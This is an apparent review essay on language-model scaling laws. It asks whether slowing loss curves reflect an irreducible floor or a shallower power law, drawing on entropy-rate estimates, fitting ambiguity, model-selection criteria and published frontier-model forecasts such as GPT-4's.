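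They repeated the analysis across separate runs, which makes it more relevant to scaling than a study of one run. They trained a 290-million-parameter model in 50 runs, on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. Learning times had a heavy tail in both data and model size. Each set of runs varied only one of the two, so neither follows the compute-optimal frontier.

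The order of learning fits the theory of Zou and colleagues. The model learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a short stretch of preceding text before those that needed a long one. It learned text from books and the web first and code last.

A controlled test shows that the shape of the curve depends on this mix of difficulties. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions with one to ten steps, using equal numbers of each length. It learned the short ones first, but its overall loss fell almost in a straight line over training time, with no clear power law. On real text, the validation loss fell 11% faster when they gave more weight to samples whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen interval.

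In this account, a break in the loss curve would appear as a kink in the distribution of learning times. Progress would slow if fewer tokens than expected were learned late, and speed up if more were. As with fits of the broken power law, a researcher could find the kink only after a run had passed it.

Wang and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a long tail. In language, complex regularities are made of simpler ones. If the number of possible regularities multiplies at each level of complexity while each one becomes rarer by a constant factor, the result is a power law. The argument sets no limit on the number of levels, so the tail would never run out, but it rests on an assumption about language, not a measurement.

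The measurements cannot show whether the tail ends. Wang and colleagues classify tokens whose loss stayed high throughout as unlearned. These can include tokens that belong to the tail, which a larger model or a longer run would learn, and tokens that belong to the floor, which nobody could predict, such as an arbitrary name or number. Their loss curves look the same until a model learns the tail tokens.

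## Whether the loss floor can be estimated independently

If researchers could measure the loss floor independently of the loss curve, they could subtract it and see whether a bend in the curve was a break or an effect of the floor. The floor should be set by the entropy rate of the text, which information theorists have been estimating since 1951.

### The entropy rate and human guessing

The conditional entropy H_n is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a reader who knows the previous n symbols and the true probabilities. More context cannot raise this average, so H_n falls or stays level as n grows. Its limit is the entropy rate, H_∞. Estimates are usually in bits per character. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and 27 equally likely symbols (the letters and the space) would carry about 4.8 bits each.

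Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, but a predictor's cross-entropy is never below the true entropy, so its loss on enough text gives an upper bound on the entropy rate. No equally simple method gives a lower bound.

In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and arrived at an upper bound on the entropy of English of about 1.3 bits per character. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked 12 people to bet on the next character of the same book. *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (2016) reports the average of these bets as 1.34 bits, while *LLMZip* (2023) cites the result as 1.3 and *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences* cites it as 1.25. People can make good guesses from little text, but these guesses may not match the true probabilities, and the samples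 were small.

### Extrapolating from compressors and neural networks

A compression program is also a predictor, and its compressed size per character is an upper bound on the entropy rate. *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* found that such estimates converge particularly slowly for English and are too high for texts of finite length.

Takahira and colleagues compressed 20 collections of text in six languages, each up to 7.8 gigabytes, and extrapolated the results to infinite length. They were testing Wolfgang Hilberg's 1990 conjecture that the entropy rate of language is zero, which would mean that information in a text grows more slowly than its length. They concluded that the rate is positive but about 20% lower than the unextrapolated figures. This estimate depends on the formula used to extrapolate. They rejected a power law with a floor because it fitted poorly, and chose a function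 that levels off more slowly and so gives a lower limit. An earlier formula had given about 1.7 bits per character for Shakespeare and 1.25 for a mixed collection of English.

In *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity* (2018), Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii replaced the compressor with a 46-million-parameter neural network that predicted English news one character at a time. Its best loss was 1.21 bits per character. Extrapolating to infinite training data gave an estimate of 1.14, and extrapolating to infinite context as well gave 1.12. Their formula has the same form as Hoffmann's two-resource law, with context length in place of model size.

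To compare this figure with a language model's loss, one multiplies by the natural logarithm of 2, which turns bits into nats, and by the average number of characters per token. At 4.8 characters per token, a typical value for English web text, 1.12 bits per character becomes

1.12 × 0.693 × 4.8 ≈ 3.7 nats per token

This assumes that news and web text are equally predictable and that both counts use the same characters. The largest AdamW model described earlier reached about 2.5 nats on web text, or roughly 0.75 bits per character. A modest language model has therefore reached a loss about a third below an estimate meant to describe infinite data and infinite context. The difference in text may explain part of the gap, but the 2018 network could also use at most 50 characters of context, about ten tokens. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* objects more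 generally that a computed entropy rate reflects the quality of the model as well as the complexity of the language.

Counting methods avoid training a model, but their estimates can be too low. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) estimated about 3.7 bits per word for a corpus of a billion words and 1.5 for a much smaller one. The 1.5 figure is probably too low, because most long word sequences occur only once in a small corpus, which makes the next word look certain. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) obtained 0.77 bits per character for English books after removing punctuation, digits and capital letters. Unlike a compression rate, this estimate can fall below the true value.

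### Longer contexts show no clear limit

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's experiment with four open language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the average loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. This is consistent with Hilberg's limit of zero, although the loss fell much more slowly than he assumed. With more context, a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. On poems, the loss seemed to level off at a higher value. Scheibner and colleagues caution that differences between genres may come from the models' training data rather than from the texts.

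Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token with a 70-billion-parameter model on 925 stories from Reddit. At four characters per token, this is about 0.92 bits per character. They also calculated an entropy without using a model's loss. They treated a text as a tree that splits at random into at most four parts at each level, down to single tokens. The tree's entropy is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured loss. But it measures uncertainty about how a text divides, not about which words it contains. For a given number of parts, it also does not depend on token length, whereas the real uncertainty per token grows with token length. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for a floor near 2.5 nats per token.

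### Predicting the exponent from the text

The way H_n approaches its limit also carries information about the loss curve. In February 2026, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used it to predict the exponent for data. Their theory needs two measured quantities:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(-g)

correlation between tokens n apart ∝ n^(-q)

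The exponent g describes how fast extra context reduces uncertainty, and q describes how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance.

With D training tokens, random sampling noise in the measured correlations is proportional to D^(-1/2). A link across n tokens stands out from the noise only if n^(-q) is larger than this, so the longest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2q)). If the model quickly learns to use all the context within this distance, its loss is close to H_n at that distance. Substituting the distance into the first law gives

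L − H_∞ ∝ D^(-g/(2q))

If the model is slow to use the context it already has, a smaller exponent takes over and the prediction fails.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They made the models large enough that only data limited the loss. The ranges for the predicted exponents come from the uncertainty in g and q, and the ranges for the measured exponents are 95% confidence intervals.

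| Text | g | q | Predicted exponent | Measured, five smallest datasets | Measured, all datasets used in the fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172–0.198 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.149–0.175 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116–0.166 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 |

The match is good, especially since the researchers made the prediction without fitting anything to the learning curves. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifts down as the fit includes larger datasets, until it barely overlaps the predicted range. The researchers expected this kind of failure once the usable distance approached the model's maximum context.

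The test provides little information about the floor, though. Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract a limit from the losses, either when estimating g or when checking the prediction. If the loss equals H_n at the usable distance, the slope of the raw loss against data is the slope of raw H_n against context divided by 2q, whatever the value of H_∞. The prediction would therefore match equally well whether the floor was zero or large. The estimate of g also depends partly on trained models, since it comes from their losses at short context lengths, although models of several designs, including one that only counts sequences, gave consistent values.

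The theory could explain a break, however. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that. If g stayed the same, a steeper decline at long distances would reduce the data exponent and slow progress, and a shallower one would speed it up. The usable distances in the experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

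### The two Chinchilla floors

Floors fitted in scaling laws are much lower than most of these outside estimates, but they are uncertain too. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 1.69 nats. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication by researchers at Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the original runs from the colours of a published plot and obtained 1.82 nats, with a standard error of 0.03.

Two errors explain why the published law fitted badly. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that their fitting program stopped too early. As a result, the constants were wrong, and the confidence interval was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs, when they had only a few hundred. They also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

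The corrected data exponent is 0.366, which raises the exponent of the compute-optimal frontier from 0.155 to 0.178. The higher floor and the larger exponent nearly offset each other within the range of Hoffmann's compute budgets, 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, where the two frontiers differ by less than 0.02 nats when calculated from the unrounded constants. They diverge at larger budgets. Reaching 1.9 nats takes about 10^24 FLOP with the original constants and 2×10^25 with the corrected ones. Reaching 1.8 nats takes about 7×10^25 FLOP with the original constants, but that loss is below the corrected floor, though within its margin of error.

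The advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data is more secure. The corrected fit gives a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found the advice robust.

### Why floors from different studies do not match

The table converts several of these figures at 4.8 characters per token. The conversion is approximate because the studies used different tokens and texts.

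| Figure | Bits per character | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's upper bound | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, extrapolated | 1.12 | 3.7 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, fitted floor | 0.96 | 3.18 |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| Largest AdamW run on FineWeb, measured loss | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted floor | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted floor | 0.51 | 1.69 |
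| AdamW ladder on FineWeb, fitted floor | 0.30 | 0.99 |

A loss floor measured per token depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Scheibner and colleagues measured 4.79 characters per token for one tokeniser on web text but 3.93 on poetry. If both kinds of text had the same uncertainty per character, the floor per token would be 22% higher on the web text.

The loss floor also depends on the kind of text. Takahira and colleagues confirmed that different written sources in one language have somewhat different entropy rates. Zhong and colleagues found that the rate was lower for children's stories than for fiction, and higher for poetry.

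A model with a limited context cannot reach the entropy rate even with unlimited compute. The floor of 3.18 nats comes from models with a context of only 50 tokens, whereas the AdamW ladder used 2,048 tokens, or about 10,000 characters. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss was still falling at that length as context grew. The training loss also averages over every position in the context, including early ones with little preceding text. With the WikiText exponent for g, the average excess over H_∞ across a long context is about 36% larger than the excess at its last position.

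Duplicated text lowers the floor because a predictor can copy what it has already seen. For this reason, Takahira and colleagues excluded collections with long repeated passages. If a model had memorised 5% of the held-out text, a floor of 1.8 nats would drop by about 0.09 nats, which is most of the difference between the two Chinchilla fits.

Fitting choices add to these differences. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that variations in formula, training set-up, evaluation and fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to replicate their results.

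### What the outside range leaves open

Trained models now give a tighter upper bound on the entropy rate of web text, about 0.75 bits per character, than human and compression estimates do. No outside estimate gives a firm lower bound. Takahira and colleagues found evidence that the rate is positive, but it depends on an extrapolation formula, and Scheibner and colleagues could not exclude zero. The floor for a ladder like the AdamW one could therefore lie anywhere from near zero to just under 2.5 nats.

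Within that range, the same curve supports very different forecasts. Under the three AdamW fits, which have floors of up to about 1 nat, reaching a loss of 2.0 nats would take 190 to 480 times the compute of the largest run. With a floor of 1.82 nats and the slope of 0.040 measured at that run's loss of 2.5 nats, it would take about 8,400 times.

The original and corrected Chinchilla floors differ by only 0.04 bits per character, half the gap between the published averages for Cover and King's single experiment. Choosing between two such fits would require an outside estimate accurate to a few hundredths of a bit per character, made on the same text and with the same context as the ladder, and no published estimate is nearly that accurate.

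## Telling a slowing power law from an approaching floor

No outside estimate of the floor is precise enough, so researchers have to infer it from the loss curve. Over the range that most scaling ladders cover, a slower power law and an approaching floor can explain a bend almost equally well.

### A floor is a power law with exponent zero

Because a floor is a power-law term with an exponent of zero, giving that term an exponent of 0.01 makes almost no visible difference. Let x be compute relative to the smallest run, and compare these two curves:

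1.5 + 1.5·x^(-0.1)

1.868·x^(-0.01) + 1.132·x^(-0.1163)

The first curve levels off at 1.5 nats, while the second has no floor and eventually falls to zero. They agree to within 0.01% from x = 1 to x = 100, and the second drops below 1.5 nats only at about x = 10^11. No affordable experiment could tell them apart. Developers wouldn't need to either, because halving the slow term would take 2^100 times the compute.

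The choice matters when the slow exponent is a few hundredths, as in the fits to the AdamW ladder, where one dataset supported three readings. Take these three curves:

1.5 + 1.5·x^(-0.1)

1 + 2·x^(-0.0704)

3·x^(-0.0443)

All three start at 3 nats and reach 2.45 nats at x = 100. In between, they never differ by more than about 0.7%.

| Compute, relative to smallest run | Floor of 1.5 | Floor of 1 | No floor | Gap between highest and lowest |
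|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.71 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 2.23 | 2.21 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.99 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.88 | 1.76 | 1.63 | 15% |

If the ladder ends at x = 100, the researcher has hardly any basis for choosing between the three curves. Yet they reach a loss of 1.6 nats at about x = 10^11.8, 10^7.4 and 10^6.2, so the most pessimistic curve needs about 400,000 times as much compute as the most optimistic one.

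Over a short range, three numbers describe a smooth curve on log-log axes: its height, its slope and its curvature. The law with a floor has three constants, so fitting it takes all three numbers. A few runs are enough to measure the height and slope. The curvature is much harder to measure, and it is the only thing that separates a high floor with a large exponent from a low floor with a small one. Write p for (L − E)/L, the share of the loss that scaling can still remove. If the largest run uses m times the compute of the smallest, a straight line between the two ends misses the middle of the curve by about

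sag ≈ α²·p·(1 − p)·(ln m)²/8

For the curve with a floor of 1.5, this is 0.17% when m is 10, about 0.65% when m is 100, and about 2.5% when m is 10,000. The only evidence for the floor in the 100-fold ladder is therefore a sag of about 0.65%.

### Range, noise and the number of runs

Three runs are enough to determine the law with a floor if they are equally spaced in the logarithm of compute. Their losses L1, L2 and L3 then give

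E = (L1·L3 − L2²)/(L1 + L3 − 2·L2)

The first curve's exact losses at x = 1, 10 and 100 give its true floor of 1.5. The table shows how a small error in only the middle run's loss changes this estimate, for those three runs and for a wider set at x = 1, 100 and 10,000.

| Error in the middle run | Floor, 100-fold ladder | Exponent, 100-fold ladder | Floor, 10,000-fold ladder | Exponent, 10,000-fold ladder |
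|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65% | 1.92 | 0.156 | 1.63 | 0.116 |
| −0.3% | 1.74 | 0.126 | 1.56 | 0.108 |
| None | 1.50 | 0.100 | 1.50 | 0.100 |
| +0.3% | 1.09 | 0.074 | 1.43 | 0.093 |
| +0.65% | 0.02 | 0.045 | 1.32 | 0.084 |

An error of 0.65% in one run is enough to remove the floor on the shorter ladder, but it moves the floor by less than 0.2 nats on the wider one. An error in the floor also distorts the exponent, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns.

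More runs average out random error. By the standard formula for the precision of a fitted parabola, detecting a sag of 0.65% at two standard errors takes about 25 evenly spaced runs if each loss has a random error of 0.5%, about 100 if the error is 1%, and about 400 if it is 2%. Telling a floor of 1.5 from a floor of 1 takes nearly four times as many runs, because their sags differ by only about a third of a percent. Doubling the orders of magnitude the ladder covers cuts the runs needed by a factor of about 15.

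Repeating runs can still take less compute than widening the range. A hundred runs spread evenly over the 100-fold ladder use about 2,200 times the compute of the smallest run, less than a single run at x = 10,000. But averaging removes only random error, and uneven tuning would produce the same false curvature however often the runs were repeated. A wider range helps against both random error and uneven tuning because it makes the true sag larger.

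### How many curves fit one ladder

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much forecasts from equally good fits can differ. They examined only the fitting step, taking the training runs as given.

Researchers usually fit scaling laws with Approach 3 from Hoffmann and colleagues. They look for the constants that minimize the total Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss squares differences smaller than 0.001 and counts larger ones roughly in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs do not dominate the fit. The search starts from a guess and adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the total. Because the total can have several local minima, the original procedure starts from a grid of 4,500 guesses for the five constants of the two-resource law and keeps the best result.

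This procedure has two weaknesses. It doesn't show how much better an undiscovered fit might be. When Mlodozeniec and Frei tested grids on four published ladders, the one closest to the standard grid, with 3,125 starting points, ended between 2% and 180% above the smallest possible penalty. A denser grid usually helped, but on one ladder 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125. The procedure also returns a single curve, even if very different constants fit the runs almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the Rashomon effect, following the statistician Leo Breiman.

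Their alternative, a branch-and-bound search, works by elimination. For one resource, they rewrite the law as

L = E + C·r^s

where C is the size of the falling term at the smallest run, r is e^(-α), and s is the logarithm of compute relative to the smallest run. Raising E, C or r can never lower the predicted loss of any run in the ladder. For a whole box of possible constants, the lowest corner therefore gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest corner gives the highest.

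Suppose a box contains floors from 1.0 to 1.2, values of C from 1.6 to 1.8 and exponents from 0.08 to 0.10. At x = 100, every law in this box predicts a loss between 2.01 and 2.45 nats, so if the measured loss is 2.50, they all miss it by at least 2%. Adding up these minimum misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the penalty anywhere in the box. If this bound is higher than the penalty of the best fit so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half. It stops when the best fit's penalty is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound, which proves that no fit in the searched range is better by more than that tolerance.

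The same elimination can find the highest and lowest loss that any near-optimal fit forecasts for a larger run. To find the highest, the algorithm examines the boxes with the largest possible forecasts first and stops at one that contains only near-optimal fits. Repeating this at many scales gives what Mlodozeniec and Frei call a certified prediction envelope, a band guaranteed to contain the forecast of every near-optimal fit in the searched range. For a law with three constants, each edge of the band took less than a minute to compute at each scale.

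The method was tested on an artificial ladder of ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. Their losses came from a broken power law without a floor, whose exponent dropped from about 0.47 to 0.33 at 1.7×10^18 FLOP, with 2% random noise added. The fitted curve was a single power law with a floor. Two fits had penalties within 1% of the optimum, but at 3×10^23 FLOP, 300 times the largest run, they differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

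The certified envelope at that scale runs from 0.120 to 0.239. The true loss, calculated from the published constants, is about 0.045, so even the most optimistic near-optimal fit is 2.7 times too high. The true curve reaches a loss of 0.12 at about 1.6×10^22 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the compute that this fit requires. The fits model the slowdown as an approach to a floor, but it came from a smaller exponent. Such an envelope measures only the ambiguity within one formula, so if the formula is wrong, the whole range can miss the true loss.

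Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this ladder so that several fits would match it. Its exponents are also far larger than those of a raw language-model curve, and its loss falls from about 9 to 0.3. They also examined four real ladders, which are better evidence of how much ambiguity developers face.

| Ladder | Runs used in the fit | Compute per run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 123 | 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 |
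| Meta's Llama 3 | 133 | 6×10^18 to 10^22 |
| Delphi, from the open-model project Marin | 81 | 3×10^18 to 4×10^20 |
| Apple's runs on DCLM, a public collection of web text | 149 | 10^18 to 4×10^22 |

For each ladder, they fitted the two-resource law by the standard procedure. They then searched for constants that fitted the runs at least as well and gave the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. With the 3,125-point grid, the compute that the two extreme curves required to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 on the least ambiguous ladder and 146 on the most ambiguous.

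These gaps could be too small or too large. Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extreme curves by local search, because they lacked the compute to certify the envelope of a five-constant law at such tight tolerances. A complete search could only widen the bands. But they also admitted every curve that matched the standard fit, which was far from optimal on some ladders, so a better optimiser would rule out some of these curves. The bands generally narrowed as the grid became denser, although their width at the true optimum is unknown.

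They also acknowledge that each loss comes from one training run with one random seed, so repeating the whole ladder could change both the best fit and the set of near-optimal fits. They kept the standard penalty, although nobody has established which penalty is best for noisy losses. They do not yet know which features of a ladder make its set of near-optimal fits narrow, which a developer planning a new ladder would want to know.

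### Evidence that could separate the two readings

A run well beyond the ladder is the most direct test. In the table of three curves, the straight line and the curve with a floor of 1.5 differ by 1.9% at ten times the largest compute, but the two curves with floors differ by only 1%. At a hundred times the largest compute, these gaps grow to 5% and 2.5%. At only twice the largest compute, the outer curves differ by less than half a percent, so a run that matches the prediction there is only weak evidence about the floor.

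Errors in the formula can hide differences this small. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several laws to the lower-compute runs of a published collection called Farseer and forecast 112 of its highest-compute runs. The best law, which lets the model-size and data terms interact, had an average error of 0.60%. Hoffmann's additive formula had an average error 3.9 times as large, about 2.3%, and did worst on runs near the best ratio of data to parameters, where its error was 3.47%. An error of 2.3% is larger than the difference in predicted loss between a floor of 1.5 and no floor at ten times the compute. If a forecast misses by that much, the researcher cannot tell whether she has the wrong floor or the wrong formula for combining data and model size.

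A researcher can run a version of the test without training anything, by hiding the largest runs and forecasting them from the rest. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about further training of the Delphi models, lets a reader do this with a slider. When the reader removes the largest run of the small ladder, the forecasts for runs of 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP get worse, and the fit collapses as the reader removes more. Zhao and Ren also recommend repeating runs with different seeds and checking whether the leftover errors drift with scale, which would reveal a changing slope or floor.

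A fitted floor that keeps falling as larger runs replace smaller ones is evidence of a slow second power law. For example, the curve 2·x^(-0.03) + x^(-0.12) has no floor, but the three-run formula gives one of 0.91 nats from runs at x = 1, 10 and 100, 0.74 from runs at 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and 0.59 from runs at 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. With a true floor, all three estimates would be the same apart from noise. The earlier table suggests that a few runs with errors of 0.3% would not give estimates precise enough to show this trend.

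Recipes with the same text, tokeniser and context length should approach the same floor, so their curves can be fitted with one shared value. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* did this with its optimisers. For five recipes, sharing the floor cuts the number of constants in the one-exponent law from 15 to 11.

How much this helps depends on how the recipes differ. If one recipe only saves compute, its curve is a shifted copy of the others, and a saving of 40% extends the range less than twofold. Recipes with different exponents are more informative. Under the law with a floor, the loss falls at a rate of α·(L − E) per unit of ln x, so a plot of this rate against the loss is a straight line that reaches zero at L = E. Different exponents give lines of different steepness, but both should reach zero at the same loss. If they clearly do not, at least one of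 the fitted floors is a limit of the recipe or an error in the fit. Lourie and colleagues found that the ranking of two transformer designs at large scale depended on whether each had its own floor.

A formula with more constants always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so a fair comparison has to penalise the extra ones. Two common criteria start from n·ln(mean squared error) for n runs and add a penalty for each constant, which is 2 for the Akaike criterion (AIC) and ln n for the Bayesian criterion (BIC). AICc, a corrected form of AIC, adds a further penalty that rises steeply as the number of constants approaches the number of runs. The table shows how far a one-break formula with a floor (six constants) must cut the squared error of a single power law with a floor (three constants) to score better on each criterion. The criteria also count the noise level as one more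 constant in each formula.

| Number of runs | Required reduction, AICc | Required reduction, BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 221-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 20 | 1.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 100 | 1.07-fold | 1.15-fold |

With ten runs, the choice between AIC and BIC can decide the result. *The topology of large Open Connectome networks for the human brain* (2015), which compares formulas for brain networks, explains the difference. Given unlimited data, BIC almost surely picks the true formula if it is among the candidates, while AIC picks the candidate closest to the truth even if the true formula is missing. The two can also disagree when there are many points. *Model selection for identifying power-law scaling* (2015) tested whether curves describing a signal's variability were straight on log-log axes. With 99 points per curve, AICc accepted a straight line for 0.2% of the curves and BIC for 16.6%.

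*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* used AICc to select a break in the curve for data and a floor in the curve for model size. The loss fell faster after the break, at roughly 27,000 to 52,000 materials, which a floor could not explain because a floor can only flatten a curve. The floor for model size is less certain. Those models were all trained on the same 20,000 materials, and when the researchers fitted data and model size together, the fit no longer needed a floor. The two-resource formula that won already levels off when data is fixed, so the earlier preference for a floor depended on which formulas were compared.

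A penalty on extra constants also favours floors when the evidence is weak. Adding a floor to a power law takes one extra constant, a second power-law term takes two, and a break takes three. If the runs cannot separate these explanations, the criterion will usually select the floor because it describes a bend with the fewest constants, and the long-range forecast will then be pessimistic. That choice would have been wrong on the artificial ladder of Mlodozeniec and Frei.

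### Reporting a band

Lee and colleagues point out that most published methods return a single curve. A band of forecasts is more useful for judging whether a bend matters, but its width depends on which uncertainties the forecaster includes. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) calculates how much the forecast changes when each constant moves slightly from its best-fit value, then combines this with the estimated errors of the constants. This works if all plausible fits lie close to the best one. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped the near-optimal constants for an artificial curve with a floor and found a long, curved region, which a calculation around the best fit can miss.

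Bootstrapping, another common method, refits the law to many random resamples of the runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that the spread of these refits covers uncertainty about the curve but leaves out the scatter of new runs around it. The paper instead uses conformal prediction, which builds the band from past forecasting errors. The researchers hide the largest runs, forecast them from the rest, record the errors and repeat this with several cut-offs. They then set the band's upper and lower edges separately, so that together they should contain 90% of new results. Because the errors come from real extrapolations, the band reflects mistakes in the formula as well as noise. It was wider for models trained on TinyStories, whose losses were hard to fit, than for Hoffmann's data.

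This method assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones, so it cannot anticipate a break beyond the largest run. Some bands leave out even more uncertainty. Zhao and Ren's illustrative 90% band widens with distance, but they calculate it for a fixed floor and a single power law, so a band like this cannot help determine whether the loss is approaching a floor.

### Why short forecasts hold up

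The fits diverge more the further they are extrapolated, so a forecast slightly beyond the ladder can be accurate even if its floor is badly wrong. When fitted to runs up to x = 100, the three example curves give forecasts that differ by less than half a percent at twice the compute of the largest run and by 1.9% at ten times. They predict that lowering the loss from 2.45 to 2.25 nats would take between 6.6 and 10.2 times the compute of the largest run. The three fits to the AdamW ladder also agree closely over the next quarter of a nat of loss reduction and diverge after that.

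Loss curves are also shallow, so forecasts of loss differ much less than forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the three curves forecast losses of 1.90 to 2.04 nats, a spread of 7%, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach 1.90 nats differ 18-fold. The gaps on the published ladders are also smaller when converted from compute to loss. With a measured slope of 0.03, a 14-fold difference in compute corresponds to about 8% of the loss and a 146-fold difference to about 16%.

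Some long forecasts succeed too. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description page for one of the Delphi models, reports a forecast the team registered before training its largest model. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Delphi is also one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits diverge at least 14-fold in compute. The results are compatible because widely scattered forecasts can include an accurate one. The small runs alone could not show which fit was right, and the large run ruled out the fits that missed its loss.

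Even short forecasts can fail. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) points out that a straight line without a floor is a good approximation only while the loss is far above its limit. The line can therefore be trusted over shorter distances as the loss approaches that limit. A change in the training recipe or text, or a sharp break just beyond the largest run, would make the forecasts from all three curves wrong.

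## Frontier models: checked forecasts and reports of slowing

The best test of a loss curve is a training run far larger than the runs used to fit it. Large AI companies are almost the only ones that pay for such runs, and a few of them have published a forecast alongside the result.

### GPT-3 and Gopher

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with the power law that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a few months earlier. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest run extended the trend by about two orders of magnitude in compute, and they saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from it, which they did not quantify.

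This was a weak test for a bend. Brown and colleagues left the vocabulary tables out of the compute count, which can make a curved frontier look straight, as Pearce and Song later showed. GPT-3 was also trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, so its loss was somewhat above the compute-optimal frontier.

Hoffmann's original constants suggest how far GPT-3 should depart from a straight line if the curve has a floor. For GPT-3's size and data they give a loss of 1.98 nats, about 0.04 above the frontier, which is the best loss for that much compute. A straight line that matches the frontier's loss and slope at a hundredth of GPT-3's compute predicts 1.87 nats, so GPT-3 should have landed about 6% above the line. A gap that size can look slight on a logarithmic plot that covers many orders of magnitude, so the result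 is compatible with both a straight line and a floor.

The following year, DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported that its models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line on a plot of loss against parameters, but that Gopher, with 280 billion, missed it noticeably. The fit varied with the text. The line still held for PG-19, a collection of old books, but failed badly for a set of news summaries. The paper offered two possible explanations, that Gopher was under-trained or that the trend departs from a power law at this scale.

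Under-training is enough to explain the bend at Gopher. The models in the series all read about 300 billion tokens, so the larger ones had less data relative to their size. With Hoffmann's constants, a straight line through the 417-million and 7.1-billion models reaches 1.77 nats at Gopher's size, while the two-resource law gives 1.97, 11% higher. DeepMind then ran the experiments behind that law and trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and outperformed it. The bend came from a poor division of compute between model size and training data, and Chinchilla's result meant it was no longer evidence of a limit.

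### The GPT-4 forecast

The longest published extrapolation of a frontier model's loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, they used this fit to predict its final loss, without using partial results from the run. They measured the loss on the company's internal code, which they had kept out of the training set. The factor of 1,000 in the report's abstract comes from a separate forecast of coding test scores.

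The report describes the accuracy as high but gives no error figure. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, training compute, training method and the make-up of its data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can see that the final point lies on the published curve, but they cannot place the curve on an absolute scale or tell whether data and model size were in balance.

Even so, this is the strongest single piece of evidence about the shape of a loss curve at large scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits an exponent of 0.120 to the digitised points, which means that a ten-thousandfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss to a third. If the exponent had dropped to 0.06 halfway along that stretch on a log scale, GPT-4 would have had about 30% more excess loss than the forecast. A break that large should have been visible on the plot unless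 the floor was so high that little excess loss remained.

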